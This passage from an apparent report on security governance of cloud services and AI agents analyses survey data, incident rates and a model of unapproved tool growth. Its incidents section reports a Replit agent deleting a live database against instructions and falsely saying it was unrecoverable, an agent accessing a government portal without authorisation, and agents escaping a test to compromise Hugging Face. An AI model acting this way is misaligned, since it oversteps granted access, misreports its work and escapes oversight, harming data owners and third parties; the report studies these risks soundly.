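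Microsoft's cloud did better. It started blocking public access by default on new storage accounts in November 2023, and the public share of its storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year. New private containers alone could explain this drop only if the total number of containers nearly doubled, so some owners probably made old public containers private or deleted them.

An unsafe default can be just as persistent. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI services come with long-lived keys already generated, and that 97% of organisations using these services leave this setting unchanged. Of the organisations that use Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, only 17% use its long-lived keys. The gap is partly because the Microsoft figure counts organisations that have keys available, while the Amazon figure counts only those that use them.

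Long-lived keys to Amazon accounts show how slowly old credentials disappear when no default removes them. Datadog found that 60% of AWS users with an active key had one more than a year old in 2024. The share was 59% in Datadog (2025), and the 2026 edition implies 57%. At that pace, the share would take about 27 years to halve. Meanwhile, the share of users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

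In 2024, more than half of the users with a year-old key had not used their credentials for 90 days. Deleting a key that seems unused is still risky, because an administrator often can't tell whether it has been abandoned or a program uses it once a year, for example to prepare the accounts. But old keys have become less common in Microsoft's cloud, where the share of applications with a key more than a year old fell from 46% in 2024 to about 34% in 2026.

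### A common login and account structure

A company that can't review every cloud service can still control how staff log in. Suppose the security team finds the marketing department's $50 mailing tool and connects it to the company's central login. Marketing staff then need a second factor to use the tool, and anyone who leaves the company loses access to it along with every other connected service. Central login gives the company roughly the same control over cloud services that device management gave it over email on phones.

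Datadog measured how organisations log in to the website where they manage their Amazon systems.

| Login method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central login only | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| Both | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Separate Amazon users only | 23% | 21% | 19% |

The share of organisations that still had user accounts separate from the central login fell from 45% to 37% in two years. At that rate, it would halve about every seven years. An organisation that has central login but keeps separate accounts has done the hard part of the job for only some of the benefit, since a thief with the password to a separate account can bypass the central login.

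Companies also brought their Amazon accounts under common management. A large company may have hundreds of accounts, because teams opened their own. Amazon's tool for grouping them, AWS Organizations, lets a central team set rules that the owner of an individual account cannot override. According to Datadog, 86% of companies used it in 2025, and about 70% had all their accounts inside it. By 2026, 96% used it. However, Datadog can measure only the accounts that customers connect to its software, so these figures leave out any account that a department opened without telling anyone.

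Few companies have used the structure to set a data perimeter, an important kind of rule that rejects requests from unfamiliar networks or accounts even if the credentials are valid. Okta's limit on internet addresses, which stopped the thief in the Salesloft case, worked on the same principle. In 2026, 55% of organisations had a data perimeter somewhere in their Amazon systems, up from 40% a year earlier. Most had set it up on individual storage buckets. The main type of company-wide policy was used for this purpose by 2.3%, and a newer type by 0.4%. Organisations may well have used company-wide policies for other purposes.

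Central management also gives intruders a better target. Each AWS organisation has one management account with power over the others, and Amazon advises customers not to run ordinary software in it. In 2026, 14% of organisations ran such software there anyway, up from 9% in 2025. An intruder who breaks into a server in the management account could take over every account in the company.

Another security company, Tenable, has found some improvement in the systems themselves. CIO Dive reports that the share of organisations with at least one cloud system that was exposed to the internet, critically vulnerable and highly privileged fell from 38% in the first half of 2024 to 29% between October 2024 and March 2025. Nearly one in ten public storage buckets in Tenable's scans still held sensitive data, close to the 10.6% that Cable and colleagues had estimated several years earlier with a different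 method. The public buckets that remain therefore don't seem any less likely to hold sensitive data than before.

### Approval by government order

The US federal government went further than most companies by making approval compulsory. It set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in 2011. Before then, a supplier that sold the same service to ten agencies might face ten security reviews. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors test the service once against a common standard, and other agencies can reuse the results when deciding whether to authorise it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014, except private clouds inside federal buildings.

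Four years after the deadline, many agencies still did not fully comply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 24 large agencies in 2018. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that 15 of them used cloud services outside the programme. One of the 15 listed 90 such services, and the other 14 listed 157 between them. Seven agencies said they used only authorised services, and two did not answer.

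That makes 247 services outside FedRAMP. Agencies reported 590 FedRAMP authorisations in the same survey, so roughly three in ten of the services they reported were outside the programme. GAO did not verify the agencies' answers, and agencies could list only the services they knew about. Of the 47 suppliers that responded, 31 said federal agencies had used services of theirs that FedRAMP had not authorised.

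A service outside FedRAMP could still have been reviewed. One agency had issued its own authorisation because the supplier was taking a long time to get through the programme. Officials at two others could not find an authorised supplier that met their needs. Another official said suppliers found compliance too expensive unless they expected enough federal customers. This is a drawback of a demanding standard, because agencies that follow it lose access to smaller suppliers.

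GAO also blamed weak enforcement. OMB tracked the services that agencies had authorised through FedRAMP but collected no data on those they used outside it. An agency that ignored the rule therefore had little reason to worry about getting caught.

Approved services did not always get a thorough review. GAO examined ten systems in four agencies. At three of the agencies, the security plans and the reports on test results left out some required information. All four had incomplete plans for fixing the weaknesses found in testing.

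The programme grew quickly, from 390 authorisations across the 24 agencies in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found a further rise of about 60% by April 2023, and a fall from 15 to nine in the number of agencies that reported using services outside the programme. OMB had still not set up the monitoring that GAO recommended in 2019.

It is harder to tell whether any of this made federal data safer. Almost half the agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but they were judging a programme they had to use. GAO did not compare breach rates for services inside and outside the programme.

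### Whether centralised organisations had fewer breaches

Universities are a good place to test whether central control prevents breaches, because some let each faculty run its own IT and others run everything from one office. Higher education also accounted for 16.8% of data breaches from 2005 to 2015, second only to healthcare, according to Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020).

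That article describes a study by Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas, who followed 504 US universities and colleges over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches. The association was stronger at universities that had a wide mix of systems and suppliers, were public or did more research.

The researchers suggest two reasons. A history department can't afford its own security specialist, but a central office can hire one and share the cost across the university. It can also warn the other departments when one finds a weakness. Both would matter more where there are many different systems, which fits the results.

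An earlier version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), covered 505 institutions and found similar results. It also found fewer breaches at universities that paid an outside company to run their security, after correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource. So the benefit may come from having specialists in charge, whether or not they work for the university.

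This does not prove that centralising IT prevents breaches, because a university that centralises may also have more careful management or less sensitive data to lose. A university may also tighten its security after a breach, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers did not rely on comparing breaches with conditions in the same year. Undetected breaches probably make the link between centralisation and fewer breaches look weaker than it is, because the universities without a complete list of their systems are mostly decentralised and are likely to miss more of their breaches.

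Research on companies is consistent with the university study. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, compared 456 US corporations. They found a lower risk of a breach at corporations that concentrated their IT staff, especially those with a lot of equipment. The risk was higher at corporations that ran a wider variety of applications. Chu and Cavusoglu (2025), in *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, found fewer breaches at organisations that bought their main business software from fewer suppliers, and argue that compatible systems are easier to manage.

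The three studies measured different things: who makes the decisions, where the IT staff work and how many suppliers the organisation uses. Their results all point the same way, which is encouraging. But none measured whether a security team had to approve a system before launch, so they can't show that approval gates work.

### Approving changes one at a time

Software teams provide some evidence on case-by-case approval. In many companies, a senior manager or a board outside the developer's team must approve any significant change to a live system. Supporters expect this to prevent failures, meaning changes that break something and need a quick repair.

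DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals, tested that expectation. Its *Accelerate* (2019) found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against boards than it appears, because DORA's measure of performance includes how often a team releases software and how long each change takes. A board that meets once a month will lower a team's score on both, even if it catches a serious mistake at every meeting. The result on failure rates is more informative, because the board exists to prevent failures.

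Even that result leaves cause and effect unclear. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after a release goes wrong, so those with boards may have had worse software to begin with. A board that had helped them catch up would then look as if it had made no difference. The report also says that earlier research found a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which, taken literally, would mean that approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the report later describes the same research as consistent with finding no benefit.

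DORA's data also supported an explanation of how approval could backfire. If approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in large batches. Suppose a team makes 40 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of breaking something. If it releases them one at a time, something breaks about once every five weeks, and the team knows which change to undo. If it releases all 40 together after a monthly board meeting, the release has a 55% chance of breaking something, and the team has 40 changes to search through. The board would have to catch many bad changes to make up for this.

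DORA's survey measures failed changes rather than breaches, which limits what its findings show about security. If a developer makes a storage bucket public so that her pictures load, the change works and the survey would not count it as a failure, but a security reviewer might well have stopped it.

DORA still recommends some review. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, advises teams to have a colleague check each change while the work is under way and to use automatic tests to catch bad changes early. The 2019 report suggests that approval boards should design the process instead of judging individual changes. A clear process also seems to help. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

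### Why standards can work where approvals don't

The university results and the DORA results can both be right, because a central office can set a standard for everyone without judging each case. Suppose people in a company's departments would mistakenly open ten storage buckets to the public in a year. If reviewers see half of those buckets and catch four mistakes in five, they prevent four. If every new bucket instead blocks public access by default, and two of the ten people turn the block off without thinking, the default prevents eight.

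The real gap is probably wider, because the block also stops mistakes that people make after a review. Blocking takes the same effort for 100 buckets as for 10,000, while every extra review lengthens the queue.

FedRAMP combines the two. It has a common standard and lets agencies share test results, which saves work, but each agency still has to authorise each service, and nothing stops an official from signing up for one that isn't on the list. FedRAMP therefore depends on agencies and officials cooperating, which Amazon's block did not. That dependence may explain why agencies were still using services outside FedRAMP nearly nine years after the deadline, although OMB's failure to check surely contributed.

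A standard of this kind lets security teams set conditions for every department at once, but it doesn't restore their power to refuse a particular tool. Much of the new control isn't theirs, either. Amazon, for example, decided when to block public access to new buckets, and a company's security team could do little before then except switch on the block for its own accounts.

Standards work best for mistakes that look the same everywhere. Almost no company wants its customer database open to the public, so a supplier can safely block public access for all its customers. But someone who knows the business has to decide whether a website chat tool should be able to read the whole customer database or only the names of people who have asked a question, because no default can settle that. A security team has more time to help with these decisions if it isn't checking the settings on every storage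 bucket.

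## Who approves AI agents today, and what has gone wrong

By late 2026 almost every large US public company had a written AI policy, but agents often started work without a security review. In one survey, fewer than half of security chiefs were confident they could identify all the agents in their organisation. Reported incident rates range from 29% to 99%, mainly because the surveys count different things. In two surveys that covered actual harm, roughly a third of companies reported it.

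### Who answered the surveys

Most surveys about AI agents come from companies that sell products to control them. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two, one for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and one for Zenity (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Both sponsors sell agent security, and each paid for its survey and helped write the questions. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned its own survey, and Okta published *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026).

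*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a report that Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, commissioned from the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results of a survey of 600 CISOs by Trellix, another security company. The audit and consulting firm EY published two surveys. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the first. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the results of the second, which EY ran with the research firm Oxford Economics.

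| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | What they reported about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Had formally adopted an agent policy: 31% |
| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents, US and UK | Agents not actively monitored and secured: 47% |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Discovered an agent or workflow unknown to security or IT, past year: 82% |
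| Okta | June 2026 | 306 CISOs and other security executives, six countries | Could identify all agents: 47% |
| Cequence | August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders, organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Lacked a reliable agent inventory: 47% |
| EY | September 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers, US public companies worth over $1 billion | Could not detect unauthorised agents: 26% |
| Trellix | October 2026 | 600 CISOs, companies with more than 1,000 employees | Lacked sufficient visibility into employees' use of AI tools: 63% |
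| EY and Oxford Economics | December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents: 6% |

The last four dates are publication dates. Okta asked respondents how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". The other sponsors' announcements describe the answers but don't include the questions, so the table uses their descriptions.

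### Approval before launch

A company can have a written AI policy and still let agents start work without review. In EY's September survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI governance policy. But Neely reports that roughly half of those piloting or deploying agents had not updated it to cover agents, and that 47% had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline. The 47% figure counts a company the same whether it did this once or every month, so it doesn't show how many agents skipped review.

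Zenity's survey found that only 31% of organisations had formally adopted a policy on agents, although 50% had at least partly documented one. Company size may explain some of the gap with EY's figure, since EY surveyed only very large companies. The rest probably comes from the difference between a policy on AI and a policy on agents. CIO Dive reports that only one in five of the more than 3,000 business and IT leaders Deloitte surveyed had a mature model for governing agents.

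The most quoted figure on approval comes from the full report on Gravitee's research, in which 14.4% of organisations had full security or IT approval for all the agents they put into use. This is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show that about 86% of agents had no approval. If every company had 20 agents, and each agent had a 91% chance of going through approval, only about 15% of companies would have approved all 20. The figure shows that exceptions are normal, but reviews could still be common. Accounts of the report differ on whether 750 or 919 people took part.

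According to Neely, 92% of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the result suggests that an approval gate has some effect at companies that use one.

In Okta's survey, 20% of companies let the team that deployed an agent manage it ad hoc. 21% controlled agents' access through shared credentials or through service accounts with broad permissions, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what.

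Approval at launch also provides little protection if the agent has more access than its job requires. Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* reports that 94% of respondents were confident their agents did not have excess access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. Mascellino adds that the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. Similarly, almost nobody removed unused permissions in cloud software.

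A company can compensate by checking an agent's authority each time it acts. For example, if an agent approved in March to draft invoices tried to change a supplier's bank details in June, the check would stop it. About a third of organisations in the Cequence survey did this. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access that the agent inherited.

### Which agents companies know about

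Although 47% of Okta's respondents agreed that they could identify all their agents, fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents claimed high visibility into their agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. If the 68% and 82% figures both cover the whole sample, at least half of all respondents claimed high visibility and had also found an unknown agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes that their confidence was misplaced.

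That may be right, but a company that searches carefully will find unknown agents and can reasonably feel more confident afterwards. The 18% that found none could include some of the worst-informed companies, because some may never have looked. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance press release is also inaccurate. It states that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents had already found the ones they reported. The survey also counted unknown "workflows", which could include automated scripts that few people would call agents.

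EY's figure of 26% has a similar problem. Neely writes that the companies in that group "concede they cannot detect" unauthorised agents, while Geller (2026), in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*, writes that many respondents weren't sure they could. The difference matters because a company that is unsure may not realise it needs to buy a detection tool.

Counts of unapproved agents are also vague. In Zenity's survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range that covers both a company with one stray script and a company with 100 agents in its customer database. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) also reports that only 15% of organisations had a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. Without an owner, nobody can tell the security team what an agent is for or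 whether it's safe to turn off.

Few companies have a formal process for retiring agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the Token survey, 21% had one, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Up-front checks were much more common, with 68% reviewing permissions and 59% clearly documenting an agent's purpose. Mascellino reports that companies had shelved or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of the abandoned agents still had credentials and access to live systems, which is the same kind of security debt as an old cloud key.

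### What monitoring software recorded

Verizon's 2026 breach report measures what people do on their computers, so it avoids some of these problems. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier.

Verizon's figure of 45%, up from 15%, counts employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not", according to the report text quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider. Many people misquote it as the share who use unapproved AI. Verdict, for example, writes that shadow AI use jumped from 15% to 45%. The summary at the top of Verizon's own press release makes the same mistake, although the text below it refers only to frequent use of AI tools.

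Verizon also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-company accounts. If this applies to the regular users, about 30% of all employees used AI regularly through a personal account. In the 2025 edition, according to DomainTools, 14% of employees were regular users and 72% of those used non-company accounts, or about 10% of all employees. The share of employees using AI through personal accounts therefore roughly tripled, while the share using company accounts grew from about 4% to 15%.

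Some employers allow personal accounts, so using one doesn't prove that an employee broke a rule. But her employer may have no record of what she uploaded.

The closest measure of unapproved tools is much lower than 45%. Security Point Break (2026) reports that more than 15% of users at the average company had unauthorised AI browser tools. This covers only one type of tool, so the total is presumably higher. Verizon also examined data from software that flags company files as they leave the network. Use of unapproved AI had become the third most common violation by insiders who meant no harm, and its share had quadrupled from the year before. Employees submitted source code more often than anything else.

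None of these figures separates agents from chatbots. An employee who pastes an email into a chatbot to fix the grammar counts as an AI user, and so does one whose agent edits live files. Verizon's data also ends in October 2025, before much of the growth in agents.

Survey respondents may not separate agents from chatbots either. In Zenity's survey from that same autumn, 43% of organisations said that more than half of their employees regularly used agents. That implies an average of at least 22% of employees across all the organisations, while Verizon found at the time that 45% used AI of any kind. It's more likely that some respondents counted chatbots as agents than that agents already made up half of all AI use.

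### Why incident rates run from 29% to 99%

The table orders the incident figures from lowest to highest, with the Cequence survey appearing twice.

| Sponsor | What respondents counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence | Agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| EY | AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Zenity | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
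| Token Security | At least one agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| Cequence | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |
| Gravitee | Experienced or suspected agent-related security or privacy incident, past year | 88% |
| Trellix | Agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident, past year | 95% |
| EY and Oxford Economics | Agent problem or near miss that needed intervention or remediation, past year | 99% |

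Suppose a sales agent tries to open the payroll files and a permission setting stops it. In the Cequence survey, this counts toward the 65% but not the 29%, because it had no consequences. It counts toward EY's 99% if someone had to step in, but clearly not toward EY's 36%. A Gravitee respondent might report it as a suspected incident. If the agent instead emails the payroll files to a customer, that would count in nearly every survey.

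TechInformed reports that 29% of respondents to the Cequence survey had measurable impact, 36% had a near miss, just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action, and 1% were unsure. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, measurable impact meant exposed data, disrupted operations, financial consequences or damage to reputation.

The two 65% figures match only by coincidence. In the Cequence survey, more than half of that 65% caught the problem before it did any damage. In the Token survey, every organisation with an incident reported some business impact, and 61% reported exposed data. If that 61% refers to organisations with an incident, agents exposed data at about 40% of all organisations surveyed, more than the 29% with any measurable impact in the Cequence survey. Token's respondents may have left out near misses or been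 quicker to call something an impact.

Trellix's 95% is high partly because large companies have many insider incidents, meaning harm by people or software with legitimate access. Pogorelec reports that agents and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of these incidents, while careless people accounted for 43% and malicious ones for 29%. If a company has ten insider incidents a year and each has a 28% chance of involving an autonomous system, the chance that at least one does is:

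1 − 0.72¹⁰ = 0.96

So one would expect a figure of about 95% if a typical company had around ten incidents a year, however minor. Pogorelec also points out that the figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious.

Gravitee's 88% includes incidents that companies only suspected. Gravitee also estimates that more than 1.5 million of the 3 million agents at large firms are "at risk of going rogue", because nobody actively monitors or secures 47% of them. But 47% of 3 million is 1.4 million, and a lack of monitoring makes misbehavior harder to notice without necessarily making it likely.

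The 29% and 36% are the most useful figures because they count only actual harm. EY's 36% covers AI of any kind, so the rate for agents alone is presumably lower. Each survey had only 202 respondents, so either figure could easily be off by six points in either direction. Cequence's sample also included only organisations that were deploying or considering agents. Between a fifth and a third of large organisations using agents had probably suffered measurable harm from one by autumn 2026. Even measurable harm is a much looser standard than Verizon's definition of a breach.

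### AI breaches in IBM's studies

In IBM's 2025 study of breached organisations, 13% reported a breach that involved their AI models, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. The 2026 figures were 21% and 92%, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

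The fall from 97% to 92% may not mean anything. Of the 602 organisations in the 2026 study, about 126 had an AI-related breach, and about ten of those had proper controls. If the 2025 study was about the same size, two or three of its breached organisations had proper controls. The rise in the share of organisations with an AI-related breach, from 13% to 21%, is more substantial, although some of it may reflect wider use of AI, which gives attackers more targets.

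Most of these incidents probably did not involve an agent exceeding its instructions. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) lists the most common causes as compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud systems that ran AI (27%). Both problems are familiar from cloud computing. The Salesloft thefts, for example, went through a connected application.

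Baker Donelson also reports that incidents involving unapproved AI ("shadow AI") rose from 20% to 43% in a year. IBM's announcement doesn't include this figure, and the law firm doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. If it means 43% of all 602 organisations, that is about 260, or twice as many as had a breach of an AI system. That's possible, because an employee can leak customer records by pasting them into an unapproved chatbot without anyone breaking into an AI system. But the number could also have risen because investigators asked about AI more often. The 43% is therefore weak evidence that unapproved AI causes twice as many breaches as it did a year earlier, and it doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

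### Three incidents with a named organisation

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software from plain-language instructions, deleted a live database. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, and held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Lemkin published his account as events unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised.

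Lemkin had authorised the agent himself. A security review would have helped only if the reviewer had asked why an agent still building the application could change live data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. Like Amazon's block on public buckets, this protects customers who never ask for a review.

Pogorelec describes two incidents from 2026. In one of them, in June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. It apparently did not reach anyone's medical records. Pogorelec doesn't name the person or organisation that ran the agent, so it's unclear whether anyone had approved the task.

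In July, agents escaped from a controlled test and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards. They had presumably approved the test, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target.

The Australian government and Hugging Face could not have prevented these intrusions by reviewing their own agents more carefully, because the agents seem to have belonged to someone else. In contrast, the public storage buckets and weak passwords from cloud adoption mainly endangered data belonging to the organisation that skipped the review and to its customers. An approval gate can stop a company's agent from harming other people, but the company that pays for the review may get little of the benefit.

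None of the three clearly involves an employee secretly running an agent. Such cases may still be common, since both an employee who causes damage with an unapproved agent and her employer have good reason to keep quiet.

### Who is pushing agents into use

These surveys don't seem to have asked who first wanted the agents, so the evidence on this is indirect. It suggests that technical staff, other departments and senior managers all play a part.

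Technical staff are more prominent with AI agents than they were with smartphones. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, agents were most common in IT (53% of organisations), followed by security (37%) and customer service and engineering (34% each). In the Token survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). Some of the agents unknown to IT may therefore have come from its own staff.

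Departments are also starting their own AI projects. In an EY poll of US technology companies, reported by CIO Dive, more than 78% of leaders said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to manage its risks. The poll found that 52% of departments' AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. About 45% of leaders reported confirmed or suspected leaks of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools. The poll covered AI in general, and leaders at technology companies probably see more of it than most leaders do.

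The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, apparently for the IT consultancy Avanade. Of these, 31% reported unapproved tools in use (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

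Most of these managers still wanted effective reviews. Of all respondents, 87% wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted approval and control to be more effective, so about 79% wanted both. These demands are compatible because a quick review can still cover what an agent is able to change. Strong governance was a top priority for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible, although respondents may have given the answer that sounded more respectable.

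Pressure from above is harder to measure. Shadow AI Watch reports that 67% of the 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in a Trend Micro study had felt pressured to approve AI projects despite security concerns. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2015 survey, 49% of IT professionals had felt similar pressure over cloud applications. The two groups are too different to compare directly, and neither figure shows who applied the pressure. Trend Micro, which sells security software, attributes the pressure to competition between companies. That fits EY's finding that 47% had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, since employees experimenting on their own rarely have deployment deadlines.

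The best evidence that security teams still have some say comes from a survey by Apono, which sells access-control software. According to 24x7, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. This includes even minor influence, since one added review step on a single project would count.

The Cequence survey is more informative because it covers projects that stopped. Companies had shelved or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and Mascellino reports that security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about 15% of all pilots. Security concerns can therefore still stop an agent, at least while it is a pilot that somebody knows about. But the decision could have been made by a business manager worried about a leak rather than a CISO, so the figure doesn't show that security teams have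 regained a veto.

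## Why unapproved agents may multiply faster than earlier tools

Agents will probably leave companies with more unapproved tools than cloud services did, because employees can now build tools cheaply instead of finding and buying them. Unlimited growth is much less certain. It depends on how often agents create further tools that nobody asked for, and there seems to be no measurement of this.

### How agents compare with cloud accounts and phones

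| Property | Cloud account | Managed phone | AI agent | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create it | Anyone with an email address and a card | A manufacturer makes it, an employee buys it | Anyone who can describe a task | Cloud |
| Whose permissions it uses | Those that people give it, often too many | Those that the owner grants to each app | Usually all of its user's | Cloud |
| How isolated it is | Separate from the laptop, but open to the internet | Each app has its own storage | Barely on a laptop, better inside a company platform | Cloud on a laptop, phone on a platform |
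| Whether it acts unprompted | Runs jobs that someone has programmed | Mostly fetches mail and updates | Chooses its own steps | Cloud, but goes further |
| Whether it creates further tools | Only as programmed | Almost never | Yes | Cloud, but goes further |

The marketing manager who once paid $50 a month for a mailing tool can now describe the tool she wants and have an agent build it. IT may then have no expense claim to find. Agents can also open the cloud accounts that such tools run on. Cloudflare (2026) describes a system, designed with the payments company Stripe, in which an agent creates an account, buys a web address and puts an application online. A person has to log in to Stripe and accept Cloudflare's terms. By default the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each supplier. That limit prevents a huge bill, but a $100 charge would not need approval at the manager's company,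 which only required it for purchases above $1,000.

Some of these building tools have worse defaults than early cloud storage did. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built or put online with AI tools. About 5,000 of these, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made every new app public unless its creator changed a setting, whereas Amazon's storage buckets were private by default.

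An agent on a laptop can usually read much more than its job requires, as the firewall could in the Capital One case. A company can reduce the risk by giving each agent its own account, which the security team can limit or close without locking out the employee. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organisations required separate accounts for agents and enforced the requirement, while another 32.2% required them but did not enforce it consistently.

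Isolation is the one way in which some agents resemble phones. In a rating of agents by type, described in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), assistants built into workplace software were among the best defended, mostly because the software already separated customers' data and limited what each role could see. Agents that operate a computer directly scored zero on checks of their output, such as blocking attempts to send data out. An employee therefore gets something like a phone's protection when she uses the assistant in her company's email system, but not when she installs an agent on her laptop.

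Many companies also let agents work without asking first. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the press release for the Token Security survey, reports that 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones, while another 13% ran fully autonomous agents. A short script that copies sales figures into a spreadsheet would probably count as low-risk, so an agent at most of these companies could write one without anyone reviewing it.

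### A model of how the tools accumulate

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show what could happen if agents create further tools. These tools include scripts, scheduled jobs, cloud accounts and connectors, which are small programs that give agents access to things like a calendar or a database. The model uses these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Number of unapproved tools this month, before agents |
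| X | Number of unapproved tools this month, with agents |
| N | Number of employees |
| A | Number of employees who have adopted unapproved tools or, in the second equation, agents |
| κ (kappa) | Tools that each adopter acquires per month, before agents |
| ρ (rho) | Tools that each agent user creates per month |
| δ (delta) | Retirement rate: share of tools that people remove or abandon each month |
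| φ (phi) | Share of tools that are themselves agents |
| σ (sigma) | New tools that each of those agents creates per month without a person asking |

For ordinary shadow IT, next month's stock consists of the tools that survive plus the new ones:

next month's S = (1 − δ)S + κA

Once every employee has adopted such tools, A equals N. The stock stops changing when removals match additions, so δS = κN and S = κN ÷ δ. For example, if a company has 1,000 employees who each acquire one tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05), and 5% of the tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), it ends up with 1,000 unapproved tools, or one per employee. The total can be large, but it levels off once there are no new adopters.

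With agents, people create tools at the faster rate ρ, and some of the tools create more. A stock of X tools contains φX agents, which add σφX tools a month:

next month's X = (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

Leaving aside what people create, the stock gains σφX tools a month and loses δX. If σφ is smaller than δ, losses eventually catch up with additions and the stock settles at ρN ÷ (δ − σφ). If σφ is larger than δ, the factor in brackets is above 1 and the stock grows by a fixed percentage every month, however few employees there are. The threshold is therefore:

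σφ > δ

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with made-up per-employee numbers. Each agent user creates one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5), and existing tools add 10% to the stock each month (σφ = 0.10). The share of employees who use an unapproved agent rises gradually, reaching 63% after ten months and eventually 100%. The table shows their example, starting with zero tools.

| | 5% retired a month | 15% retired a month |
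|---|---|---|
| Tools per employee after two years | 11 | 5 |
| Tools per employee after five years | 112 | 9 |
| In the long run | Grows 5% a month | Settles at 10 |

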